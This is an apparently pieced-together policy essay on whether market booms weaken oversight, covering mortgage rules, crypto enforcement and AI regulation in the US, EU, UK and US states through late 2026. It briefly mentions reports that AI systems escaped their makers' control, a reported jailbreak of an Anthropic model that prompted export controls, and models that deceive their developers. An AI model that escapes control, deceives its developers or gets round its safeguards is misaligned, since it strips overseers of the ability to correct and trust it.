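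Public support for home ownership was strong. Dagher cites a count of more than 700 House votes on affordable housing, home ownership or subprime lending between 1993 and 2007. The government raised the share of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases that had to meet affordable-housing goals from 30 percent in 1992 to 55 percent in 2007. In 2005 a member of Congress proposed a bill against predatory lending, but it never came to a vote. A rival bill that would have replaced the state laws with a single federal standard also failed. The industry didn't need the rival bill, because the OCC had already given national banks most of what it offered.

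The OCC's 2004 exemption came during the boom, as expected if booms weaken oversight, but it is uncertain whether the boom caused it. The OTS had adopted almost the same rule in 1996, before subprime lending took off, and the OCC's legal position was even older. The boom did make the exemption more valuable to banks, which gave them more reason to ask for it. It also prompted the state laws that the OCC overrode.

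### Dodd-Frank and the 2018 rollback

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 reversed much of this. It abolished the OTS, narrowed the OCC's power to override state consumer laws and ended the exemption for companies that national banks owned. The Fed's authority over abusive mortgages passed to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Fed funds without a yearly vote in Congress. The act also required lenders to check that borrowers could repay their loans, a rule that covered nearly all home loans.

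Public support for financial regulation began to fall soon after 2012, as the economy recovered, according to polls that Dagher cites. On January 25, 2017, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares passed 20,000, about 40 percent above its peak in the housing boom. Nine days later President Trump ordered a review of financial regulation, and in June the House passed a bill to remove the core of Dodd-Frank, but the Senate did not pass it.

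A narrower law passed in May 2018, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. It raised the threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter bank standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the ban on trading for their own profit. The Fed could still apply the stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it relaxed many of them. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was one of the banks that benefited.

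The change of president clearly mattered, but it doesn't explain the whole rollback. Seventeen senators in the Democratic caucus voted for the 2018 law, which needed some of their votes to overcome a filibuster. Several faced re-election that year in states Trump had won. Many also thought, as Coffee did, that the old threshold had been too low.

Lawmakers were much more careful with the mortgage rules. They kept the requirement that lenders check a borrower's ability to repay, but eased it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets if they kept the loan. Such a bank would lose its own money if the borrower defaulted, unlike lenders in 2005 that sold their loans to investors.

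## How did crypto enforcement move with the market?

Crypto-assets, digital tokens such as bitcoin that people trade on shared computer ledgers, went through three booms and three slumps between 2017 and 2026, which gives more chances to compare oversight with prices than the single housing boom of the 2000s. US agencies tightened their oversight during the first two booms and much further after the 2022 crash. They maintained it while prices recovered, then dropped most of it in early 2025, weeks after a change of president and while the price of bitcoin was falling.

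### Actions and prices

The table sets the main federal actions beside the approximate price of bitcoin at the time.

| Date | Action | Oversight | Bitcoin price | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | SEC report on token sales | Tighter | $2,600 | +290% |
| December 2020 | SEC sues Ripple | Tighter | $23,800 | +220% |
| October 2021 | Justice Department creates a crypto enforcement team | Tighter | $55,000 | +420% |
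| May 2022 | SEC enlarges its crypto unit | Tighter | $38,000 | −35% |
| June 2023 | SEC sues Binance and Coinbase | Tighter | $26,000 | −15% |
| February 2025 | SEC drops the Coinbase suit | Looser | $85,000 | +50% |
| April 2025 | Justice Department disbands its team | Looser | $79,000 | +15% |
| July 2025 | GENIUS Act | Mixed | $118,000 | +85% |

Three of the five tightening steps came when bitcoin had more than tripled in a year. In 2017, the SEC reported that tokens sold to the public by The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software, were securities, like shares. Anyone selling such tokens therefore had to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The SEC brought no case over The DAO itself. It set up a small unit for online and crypto cases that September, but companies kept raising billions of dollars from token sales. Bitcoin reached almost $20,000 in December 2017 and fell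 to about $3,200 a year later.

The SEC sued Ripple, which had sold $1.3 billion of its own token, in the same month that bitcoin's price passed its 2017 record. The Justice Department formed its crypto enforcement team a month before bitcoin's next peak, near $69,000.

These steps were small compared with the market. The total value of crypto-assets grew from about $100 billion in mid-2017 to nearly $3 trillion in November 2021, when the SEC's unit had only about 30 posts. The SEC also left the largest exchanges alone while the boom lasted. In April 2021 it cleared the paperwork for Coinbase, the biggest US exchange, to list its shares on Nasdaq. Two years later it sued Coinbase for running much the same business without registering as an exchange. The SEC had known for years what Coinbase did, although clearing the paperwork didn't mean approving the business.

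### After the crash

Crypto prices began to crash before any scandal. In May 2022, when bitcoin was already down by almost half from its peak, the SEC expanded its crypto enforcement unit from about 30 posts to 50. Days later TerraUSD, a token that was supposed to stay at one dollar, collapsed along with its sister token, and investors lost about $40 billion. In November the exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

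Enforcement then rose fast. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 20 SEC crypto cases in 2021, 30 in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. In 2023 and 2024 combined, the SEC brought roughly as many crypto cases as in the eight years to 2020. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, brought 18 crypto cases in its 2022 budget year and 47 in the next, about half of all its cases that year. In November 2023, Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

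Bitcoin's price more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, so the busiest years for enforcement were also boom years. This is partly because an investigation can take a year or more, and many of the 2023 cases concerned what firms had done in the 2021 boom. This lag makes the number of cases a poor guide to a regulator's attitude during a boom. But the SEC also opened new investigations in 2024, when bitcoin was at record highs, and warned several large firms that it might sue them.

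Critics reasonably objected that the SEC sued firms for failing to register but had not written rules explaining how a crypto exchange could do so. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to better explain its refusal to write them. Courts also disagreed over which tokens were securities. In 2023 a judge ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold tokens directly to large investors, but not when it sold them to the public on exchanges.

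### The turn in 2025

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, left the same day. The next day the acting chairman set up a crypto task force to write friendlier rules. By the end of May the SEC had dropped its suits against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance. It had also replaced the 50-post unit with one of about 30 people who cover other kinds of online fraud as well as crypto. In April the Justice Department disbanded its crypto team and told prosecutors to stop bringing cases that amounted to regulating the industry. Cornerstone Research counted 13 SEC crypto cases in 2025, and five came in the weeks before Gensler left.

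The SEC said it dropped the Coinbase suit to rethink its approach to crypto, not because of any judgment on the merits. A judge had already let most of the suit proceed. Dropping the case was close to forbearance, though whether Coinbase had broken the law remained undecided.

Bitcoin's price does not explain the timing of the enforcement pullback well. Bitcoin reached a record of about $109,000 on the day of the inauguration. It was more than a fifth below that when the SEC dropped the Coinbase suit, and lower still when the Justice Department closed its team. If rising prices were enough to stop enforcement, it should have stopped in 2024, when bitcoin was rising. Over 2025, when the SEC brought the fewest cases, bitcoin fell by about 6 percent.

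The election explains the timing much better, since the agencies reversed themselves within weeks of getting new leaders. It also probably explains part of the price rise. Bitcoin went from about $69,000 on election day to more than $100,000 a month later, largely because investors expected looser rules. Because the price rose before the rules changed, a simple comparison of prices and enforcement could wrongly suggest that the boom caused the deregulation.

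But loosening had support in both parties before the election. In May 2024, with Democrats in control of the Senate and the White House, the Senate voted 60 to 38 to cancel SEC accounting guidance that made it costly for banks to hold customers' crypto. President Biden vetoed the measure. The same month, 71 House Democrats joined most Republicans in passing a bill to move much of crypto from the SEC to the CFTC. Bitcoin's price had set a record two months earlier. These votes didn't change the law, but they are the best evidence in this period for a market effect that doesn't depend on a change of government.

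Trump's position changed too. In 2021 he said that bitcoin "seems like a scam", but in July 2024 he promised a bitcoin conference that he would fire Gensler on his first day. By then the industry had become a large donor, and that September his family helped launch a crypto business. The boom may therefore have affected enforcement through the election, by giving a candidate reasons to take the industry's side. Crypto firms would have wanted Gensler gone even if they had been half as rich, but they would have had less to offer a candidate.

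### What Fairshake spent

Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Together with two affiliates, it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, usually on advertisements that didn't mention crypto. About $10 million went to opposing Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and about $40 million to opposing Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate committee that handles crypto bills. Brown lost by less than four percentage points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so it's hard to attribute his defeat to Fairshake.

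Two years later the industry spent more and did worse. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that crypto committees spent over $170 million on the 2026 midterms, out of roughly $260 million in available funds. They spent about $64 million of it in Ohio, where Brown ran again and this time won. The simplest explanation for both results is that Republicans had a good year in 2024 and Democrats had one in 2026.

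Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidate won all 74 races where that candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, where a coin toss would have produced about nine wins. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing sides. White is a longtime critic of the industry, but her tally rests on spending records and election results. The money may still have helped, because Fairshake may have chosen races its candidates would otherwise have lost by more. In Nebraska it spent about $13.5 million against an independent challenger, and the Republican senator it favored held on.

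Money can also influence Congress without winning elections. White thinks much of the committees' power over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. After 2024, every senator could see that voting against the crypto industry might bring $40 million of hostile advertising. AI companies have since funded super PACs of their own.

The GENIUS Act is the most likely example of such influence. The Senate passed it in June 2025 by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it in July by 308 to 122. The act covers stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back each dollar of tokens with a dollar of cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt. They must also publish their reserves every month, and they may not pay interest to holders. The act puts approved stablecoins outside securities law, so the SEC cannot police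 them as securities.

The act added federal rules near the height of a boom, with the industry's support. Stablecoin companies wanted a legal status that banks and large retailers would trust, and the reserve rule cost the soundest of them little. Crypto's price and popularity also helped the act, as the stablecoin market had grown past $200 billion. Lawmakers who feared another collapse like TerraUSD's had a good reason to vote for it regardless of what Fairshake might do. As with the mortgage lenders' contributions before 2008, the votes alone don't show how far lawmakers feared the industry's money and how far they agreed with its case.

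Fear of the industry's money was not enough to get its main goal, the Clarity Act, through the Senate. On September 15, 2026, seven weeks before the midterms, the Senate refused to take up the bill. The motion got 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed, according to *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (EconoTimes, 2026). The House had passed its version in July 2025 by 294 to 134.

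The Clarity Act would divide crypto oversight between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its network qualified as "mature", according to Amendment's summary of the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Exchanges and brokers would have to register and keep customers' assets separate, a safeguard that FTX lacked, but some services that run purely on software would be exempt. The CFTC had about 700 staff in 2024 and the SEC about 5,000, so although the act would add rules, the transfer could weaken enforcement unless Congress gave the CFTC much more money.

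### Europe's fixed dates

The European Union wrote its crypto law during the same boom and bust and didn't reverse it. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation partly because Facebook had announced plans for a global currency. The proposal came in September 2020, when bitcoin cost less than $11,000. Governments agreed on a common position in November 2021, the month of the price peak, and reached a deal with the European Parliament in June 2022, with bitcoin near $20,000. The law set the dates when its rules would start. The stablecoin rules applied from June 30, 2024, three weeks after European elections, and the rest from December 30, when bitcoin was above $90,000.

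The rules affected the market during the new boom. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, didn't seek approval in the EU, and by the spring of 2025 the main exchanges had stopped offering the coin for trading to European customers. Coffee's explanation for Europe's steadiness after 2008 also applies here, because undoing the regulation would have needed the agreement of the Commission, the Parliament and most governments. But the law had also given the industry something it wanted, a single license valid in all 27 countries, so companies had less reason to fight it than Coinbase had to fight the SEC.

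Enforcement has been less steady than the law. National regulators issue the licenses, and a firm can choose which country to apply in, much as American mortgage lenders chose their regulators by switching charters. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority found that Malta had approved one crypto company without examining it closely enough. Two months later, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for central supervision of the largest firms.

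### Since the fall in prices

Bitcoin peaked above $126,000 in October 2025 (VPNLab.io, 2026, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears*). By December 2, 2026, it was 53 percent below that record (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*). On December 5 it fell to $40,907, its lowest since January 2024. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) links the latest drop to official warnings that advances in AI could weaken widely used encryption.

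The slump has brought no clear tightening in the United States so far. The Senate's refusal to take up the Clarity Act left existing law in place, and the agencies still decide how much of it to enforce. Their leaders answer to the same president who promised the industry relief. The bill's current text lapses on January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins. *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects no progress until 2028, while others in the industry expect agencies to keep shaping the rules in the meantime.

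It may also be too early. Stock prices had been falling for 27 months when WorldCom's fraud pushed Congress to act in 2002, and FTX failed a year after the 2021 crypto peak. The crypto market has been declining for 14 months and has had at least one large shock, a $6.3 billion breach at Binance in October 2026 (Cabral 2026, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*). The Democrats' gains in November could make Congress less friendly to the industry, but the party is divided over crypto.

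The SEC dismissed Gensler's suits against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance "with prejudice", which bars it from suing over the same claims again. A stricter chairman could bring cases over later conduct, but would first need to rebuild the staff.

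## Has the AI boom weakened national and European oversight?

Federal oversight of AI, like that of crypto, began to loosen as soon as President Trump took office in January 2025. But in June 2026 the same administration tightened its control of AI, cutting off access to one company's newest models for 18 days. The European Union (EU) postponed part of its AI law, and the United Kingdom put off a law it had promised. Rules meant to protect the public generally became weaker or came later, while the US government took closer and more secretive control of models that could help hackers or foreign rivals.

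| Date | Move | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US revokes its 2023 executive order on AI | Looser |
| By May 2025 | About 420 staff leave the US testing office's parent agency | Looser |
| During 2025 | UK puts off its AI bill | No new rules |
| June 2025 | US drops "safety" from the testing office's name | Narrower aims |
| June 2, 2026 | US order sets up classified tests of frontier models | Tighter, but voluntary |
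| June 9, 2026 | Press reports that the US testing office must stop publishing | Less public |
| June 12–30, 2026 | US export controls shut off Anthropic's newest models | Tighter, briefly |
| July 2026 | EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI | Looser |
| September 2026 | US companies sign a voluntary safety pact | Unclear |
| December 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" apps takes effect | Tighter |

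### What the United States dropped in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, so the election is enough to explain the timing.

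The revocation removed less oversight than it might seem. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The AI Safety Institute stayed open inside the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't cover other frontier developers or require NIST to publish its findings.

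Szakal (2025) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that NIST had lost about 420 of its roughly 3,400 employees by May 2025. Most took paid resignation, early retirement or a buyout, and the agency also let go of some probationary staff. The cuts were government-wide and had nothing to do with AI, and it isn't clear how many of those who left had worked on it.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The UK's Labour government had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier, which suggests the US change was not purely partisan. CAISI continued to test models after the change. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses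 in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model.

### A flat budget in a growing industry

The administration proposed cutting NIST's research funds from $857.2 million to $707.2 million for 2026, according to March figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Congress gave the agency $843.9 million instead, in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Lawmakers set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

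Three months later the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to June figures from Gates and Szakal. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives a total of $27 million, apparently because it leaves out $0.9 million of routine adjustments. The money would help pay for 34 new posts. The administration was protecting AI testing from the cuts it proposed for NIST's laboratories as a whole, which would lose about 14 percent of their funds, including $28 million for quantum research and $19 million for biotechnology.

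Congress has not enacted a budget for 2027. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that lawmakers had passed a stopgap that lasts until December 11. According to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, it keeps agencies at existing funding levels, and Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that writes spending bills, expects another stopgap to last until February or March. Under a stopgap, CAISI has roughly the money it had in 2026.

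With that money, the center fell far behind the industry's spending. By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of as much as $740 billion in capital spending for the year, based on company figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026).

| | CAISI's budget | Four companies' capital spending | Budget per $1 million of spending |
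|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $410 billion | $24 |
| 2026 | $10 million | up to $740 billion | $14 |
| Budget requested for 2027, spending planned for 2026 | $28 million | up to $740 billion | $38 |

CAISI would have needed a budget of about $18 million in 2026 to keep up with growth in the four companies' spending since 2025. The requested $28 million would raise the ratio of its budget to their spending above the 2025 level, where it would stay until they spent about $1.15 trillion a year.

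Capital spending is only a rough guide to CAISI's workload. A bigger data center doesn't mean more models to test, and Amazon and Microsoft build many data centers to rent to other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models most need testing, are not among the four. The work per model may also have grown faster than the spending, since an agent that can spend a day breaking into a computer network takes longer to test than a chatbot that answers questions. Since June 2026, other agencies with undisclosed budgets have also been testing models, so the ratio no longer covers the whole federal effort.

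CAISI's $10 million in funding is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

The industry does not seem to have caused the shortage. In April 2026, 26 organizations signed a letter asking Congress for more money for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, signed first, and the other signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association. OpenAI has also called for more funding for CAISI. A company that wants customers to trust its models benefits from a well-funded tester that cannot block releases.

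### Testing behind closed doors

On May 22, 2026, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that Trump had called off an executive order on AI safety because he was concerned it would inhibit growth. Eleven days later he signed a different one, Executive Order 14409. It opens by stating that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced AI brings new risks to national security.

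*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or permit.

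Trump's order is weaker in law than Biden's 2023 order but possibly stronger in practice. Biden's order required companies to report on their tests, while participation under Trump's is voluntary. But if companies agree, officials can learn more from 30 days with a model than from a company's own report. Trump's order also covers a narrower range of dangers. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems behave in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

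A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess such models. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials. He praised CAISI's published work on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models and asked the administration to let it publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

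The halt also contradicted the administration's April budget request, which asked Congress for $5 million for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The House Science Committee still listed that item in July.

Critics suspect that the White House wants to spare American companies from embarrassing findings. This is possible, but the two reports that Budd cited made Chinese models look bad, so suppressing such work would not help American firms. A wish to keep hacking abilities secret is a more convincing motive, since a public report on what a model can break into might also help attackers. That would justify withholding some details, but not every result.

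CAISI has also lost much of its independence. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, while others fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

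Some public testing continued. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST was launching a program to grade models' performance in selected areas. The grades are useful to buyers, but grading performance is different from looking for dangers.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the secret US process for evaluating AI is. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the process, and in September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considered this a very partial disclosure. The White House then declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

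### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licenses for new models under his order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose one. Its directive barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no quick way to separate those users from the rest, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

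The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, wrote that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reportedly sent the administration an account of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. White House officials then worried that China might get access to Mythos 5, which is stronger than Fable 5 at cybersecurity.

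Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak mattered. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic was losing business when it wrote this, so its account is not neutral, but the government never published a competing one. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block dangerous models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

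The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day, in what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The White House had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials dropped that limit within weeks too.

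The directive constrained a frontier developer more than anything the US government had done before. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) is critical of it, drawing on two legal scholars who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and think it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Informal talks ended both restrictions, so other companies learned little about what would trigger the next one. However, by showing it could shut down a model overnight, the administration probably made its voluntary testing program harder to refuse.

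In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, the administration again preferred cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that it announced an accord with leading companies on September 29, and that Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. The same day, he ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

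### Later dates in Brussels and London

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and set the dates when its rules would start to apply. Rules for "high-risk" AI were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules require companies to assess these systems for risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee them.

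In July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, and moved the two start dates for high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

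The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, which was true. Without standards, a bank or hospital would have had to guess what the law required, and a late rule may work better than one that nobody can follow. But officials already knew in July 2025 that the standards were running late, and refused a delay then. Between July and November the standards slipped further, companies kept lobbying, and the US government kept complaining about European technology rules. The dates alone don't show which of these changed the Commission's mind.

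The postponement shows that fixed dates are weaker protection than the EU's crypto law suggested. The division of power that Coffee credited for Europe's steadiness did not prevent it, because the Commission, the European Parliament and the national governments all agreed to the change within about eight months. But they kept the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have been in force since August 2025, cover the most capable systems and matter most for AI safety in the narrow sense.

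Since December 2, 2026, the same amendment has also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, as well as AI-generated sexual images of children, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). Lawmakers took up the idea after a public outcry in January over sexualized images that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Few investors or governments wanted to defend such apps, so the ban barely affected Europe's growth.

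British oversight has funding but no binding rules on frontier developers. Labour promised such rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models before it won the July 2024 election, and the government repeated the plan in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its legislation. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to avoid getting out of step with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and was at least a year away.

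### What drove the moves

The change of president explains the loosening in early 2025 well, but later events less well. A change of party can't explain the British delay, because the party that promised the bill also postponed it. Nor does it explain the European delay, since the same Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, oversaw both the Act and its postponement, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in 2024. These are the clearest cases of loosening without a new party in charge. They aren't fully independent of US politics, because the new American government was pressing both London and Brussels to go easy on US technology firms.

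Officials themselves cite fear of losing growth more often than any other cause. Trump gave it as his reason for dropping the May order, and the June order credits deregulation with releasing "tremendous technological growth and economic investment". This fits the price-of-restraint explanation. However, politicians also say such things in years without a boom, so these statements alone don't show how much the boom contributed.

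Rivalry with China has been used to argue both for and against tighter oversight. In September, Trump backed self-regulation and promised to keep the country's lead, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). But officials cut off Fable 5 partly because they feared that China would use the technology, and they asked for a larger CAISI budget to secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Part of that money would pay for tests of Chinese models. A government that sees AI as a race will avoid slowing its own companies, but it will also want to know what their models can do and who can use them.

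The tightening of June 2026 was mainly due to what the new models could do. Both the executive order and the export controls dealt with hacking, an ability that security officials could test. In the formula for the best level of stringency, the possible loss had risen enough to outweigh a high cost of restraint. The losses from other dangers, such as unfair hiring software or a model that deceives its developers, are harder to see or further off, and governments mostly waited or relied on companies' promises to address them.

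The evidence that company money drove these decisions is the weakest. European firms lobbied openly for the pause and got most of what they wanted. In the United States, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, while other company heads praised a proposal for an industry-run regulator. Companies were on both sides, and Anthropic, one of the richest, could not prevent the June directive. Money might have mattered more in keeping bills from coming to a vote, but that kind of influence leaves few dated decisions to examine.

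Share prices have been falling since October, but neither the United States nor the EU has reversed its loosening of oversight. Two months is too short to tell whether a weaker boom will make governments more willing to regulate. The next scheduled evidence from Washington will probably come with the 2027 budget, when Congress decides whether CAISI gets its $28 million.

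## Have US states and voters resisted the pressure?

While the federal government loosened or delayed its AI safety rules, several US states passed binding ones. The White House and members of Congress have tried since 2025 to override the state rules but had not succeeded by December 2026. The state laws that survived, however, require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. Voters are worried about AI, but the November 2026 elections are weak evidence that they want stricter safety rules.

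### From a veto to a signature

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the strictest AI safety bill any state legislature had passed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

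The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had already weakened it that August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size, when a small model in a dangerous setting could do as much harm as a large one.

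Exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The Nasdaq was about a quarter higher than when he vetoed the first bill, so he accepted an AI safety law during a bigger boom. The main difference was that SB 53 required much less.

SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026). Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state cannot block a release, and Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits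 shortly before the final vote.

Lawmakers weakened New York's RAISE Act more before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

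| Measure | Who has the main duties | Bars dangerous releases? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Yes | 30% of the cost of the computing used for training |
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Yes | $30 million |
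| RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | $3 million |

The largest fines in New York, and under SB 1047, were for repeat violations.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law goes further than California in one respect, by introducing the outside audits that California had dropped. California's SB 813 relies on state-approved private organizations to check developers' safety work. Its first version, in 2025, offered companies that passed this check a defense against lawsuits over harm their models caused, which would have made certification very valuable to them.

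States did add oversight during the boom, but it was not very strict. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies got their way mainly on thresholds, audits and fines, details that few voters follow. Turning industry practice into law still has some value, because a company that ignores its own published safety framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

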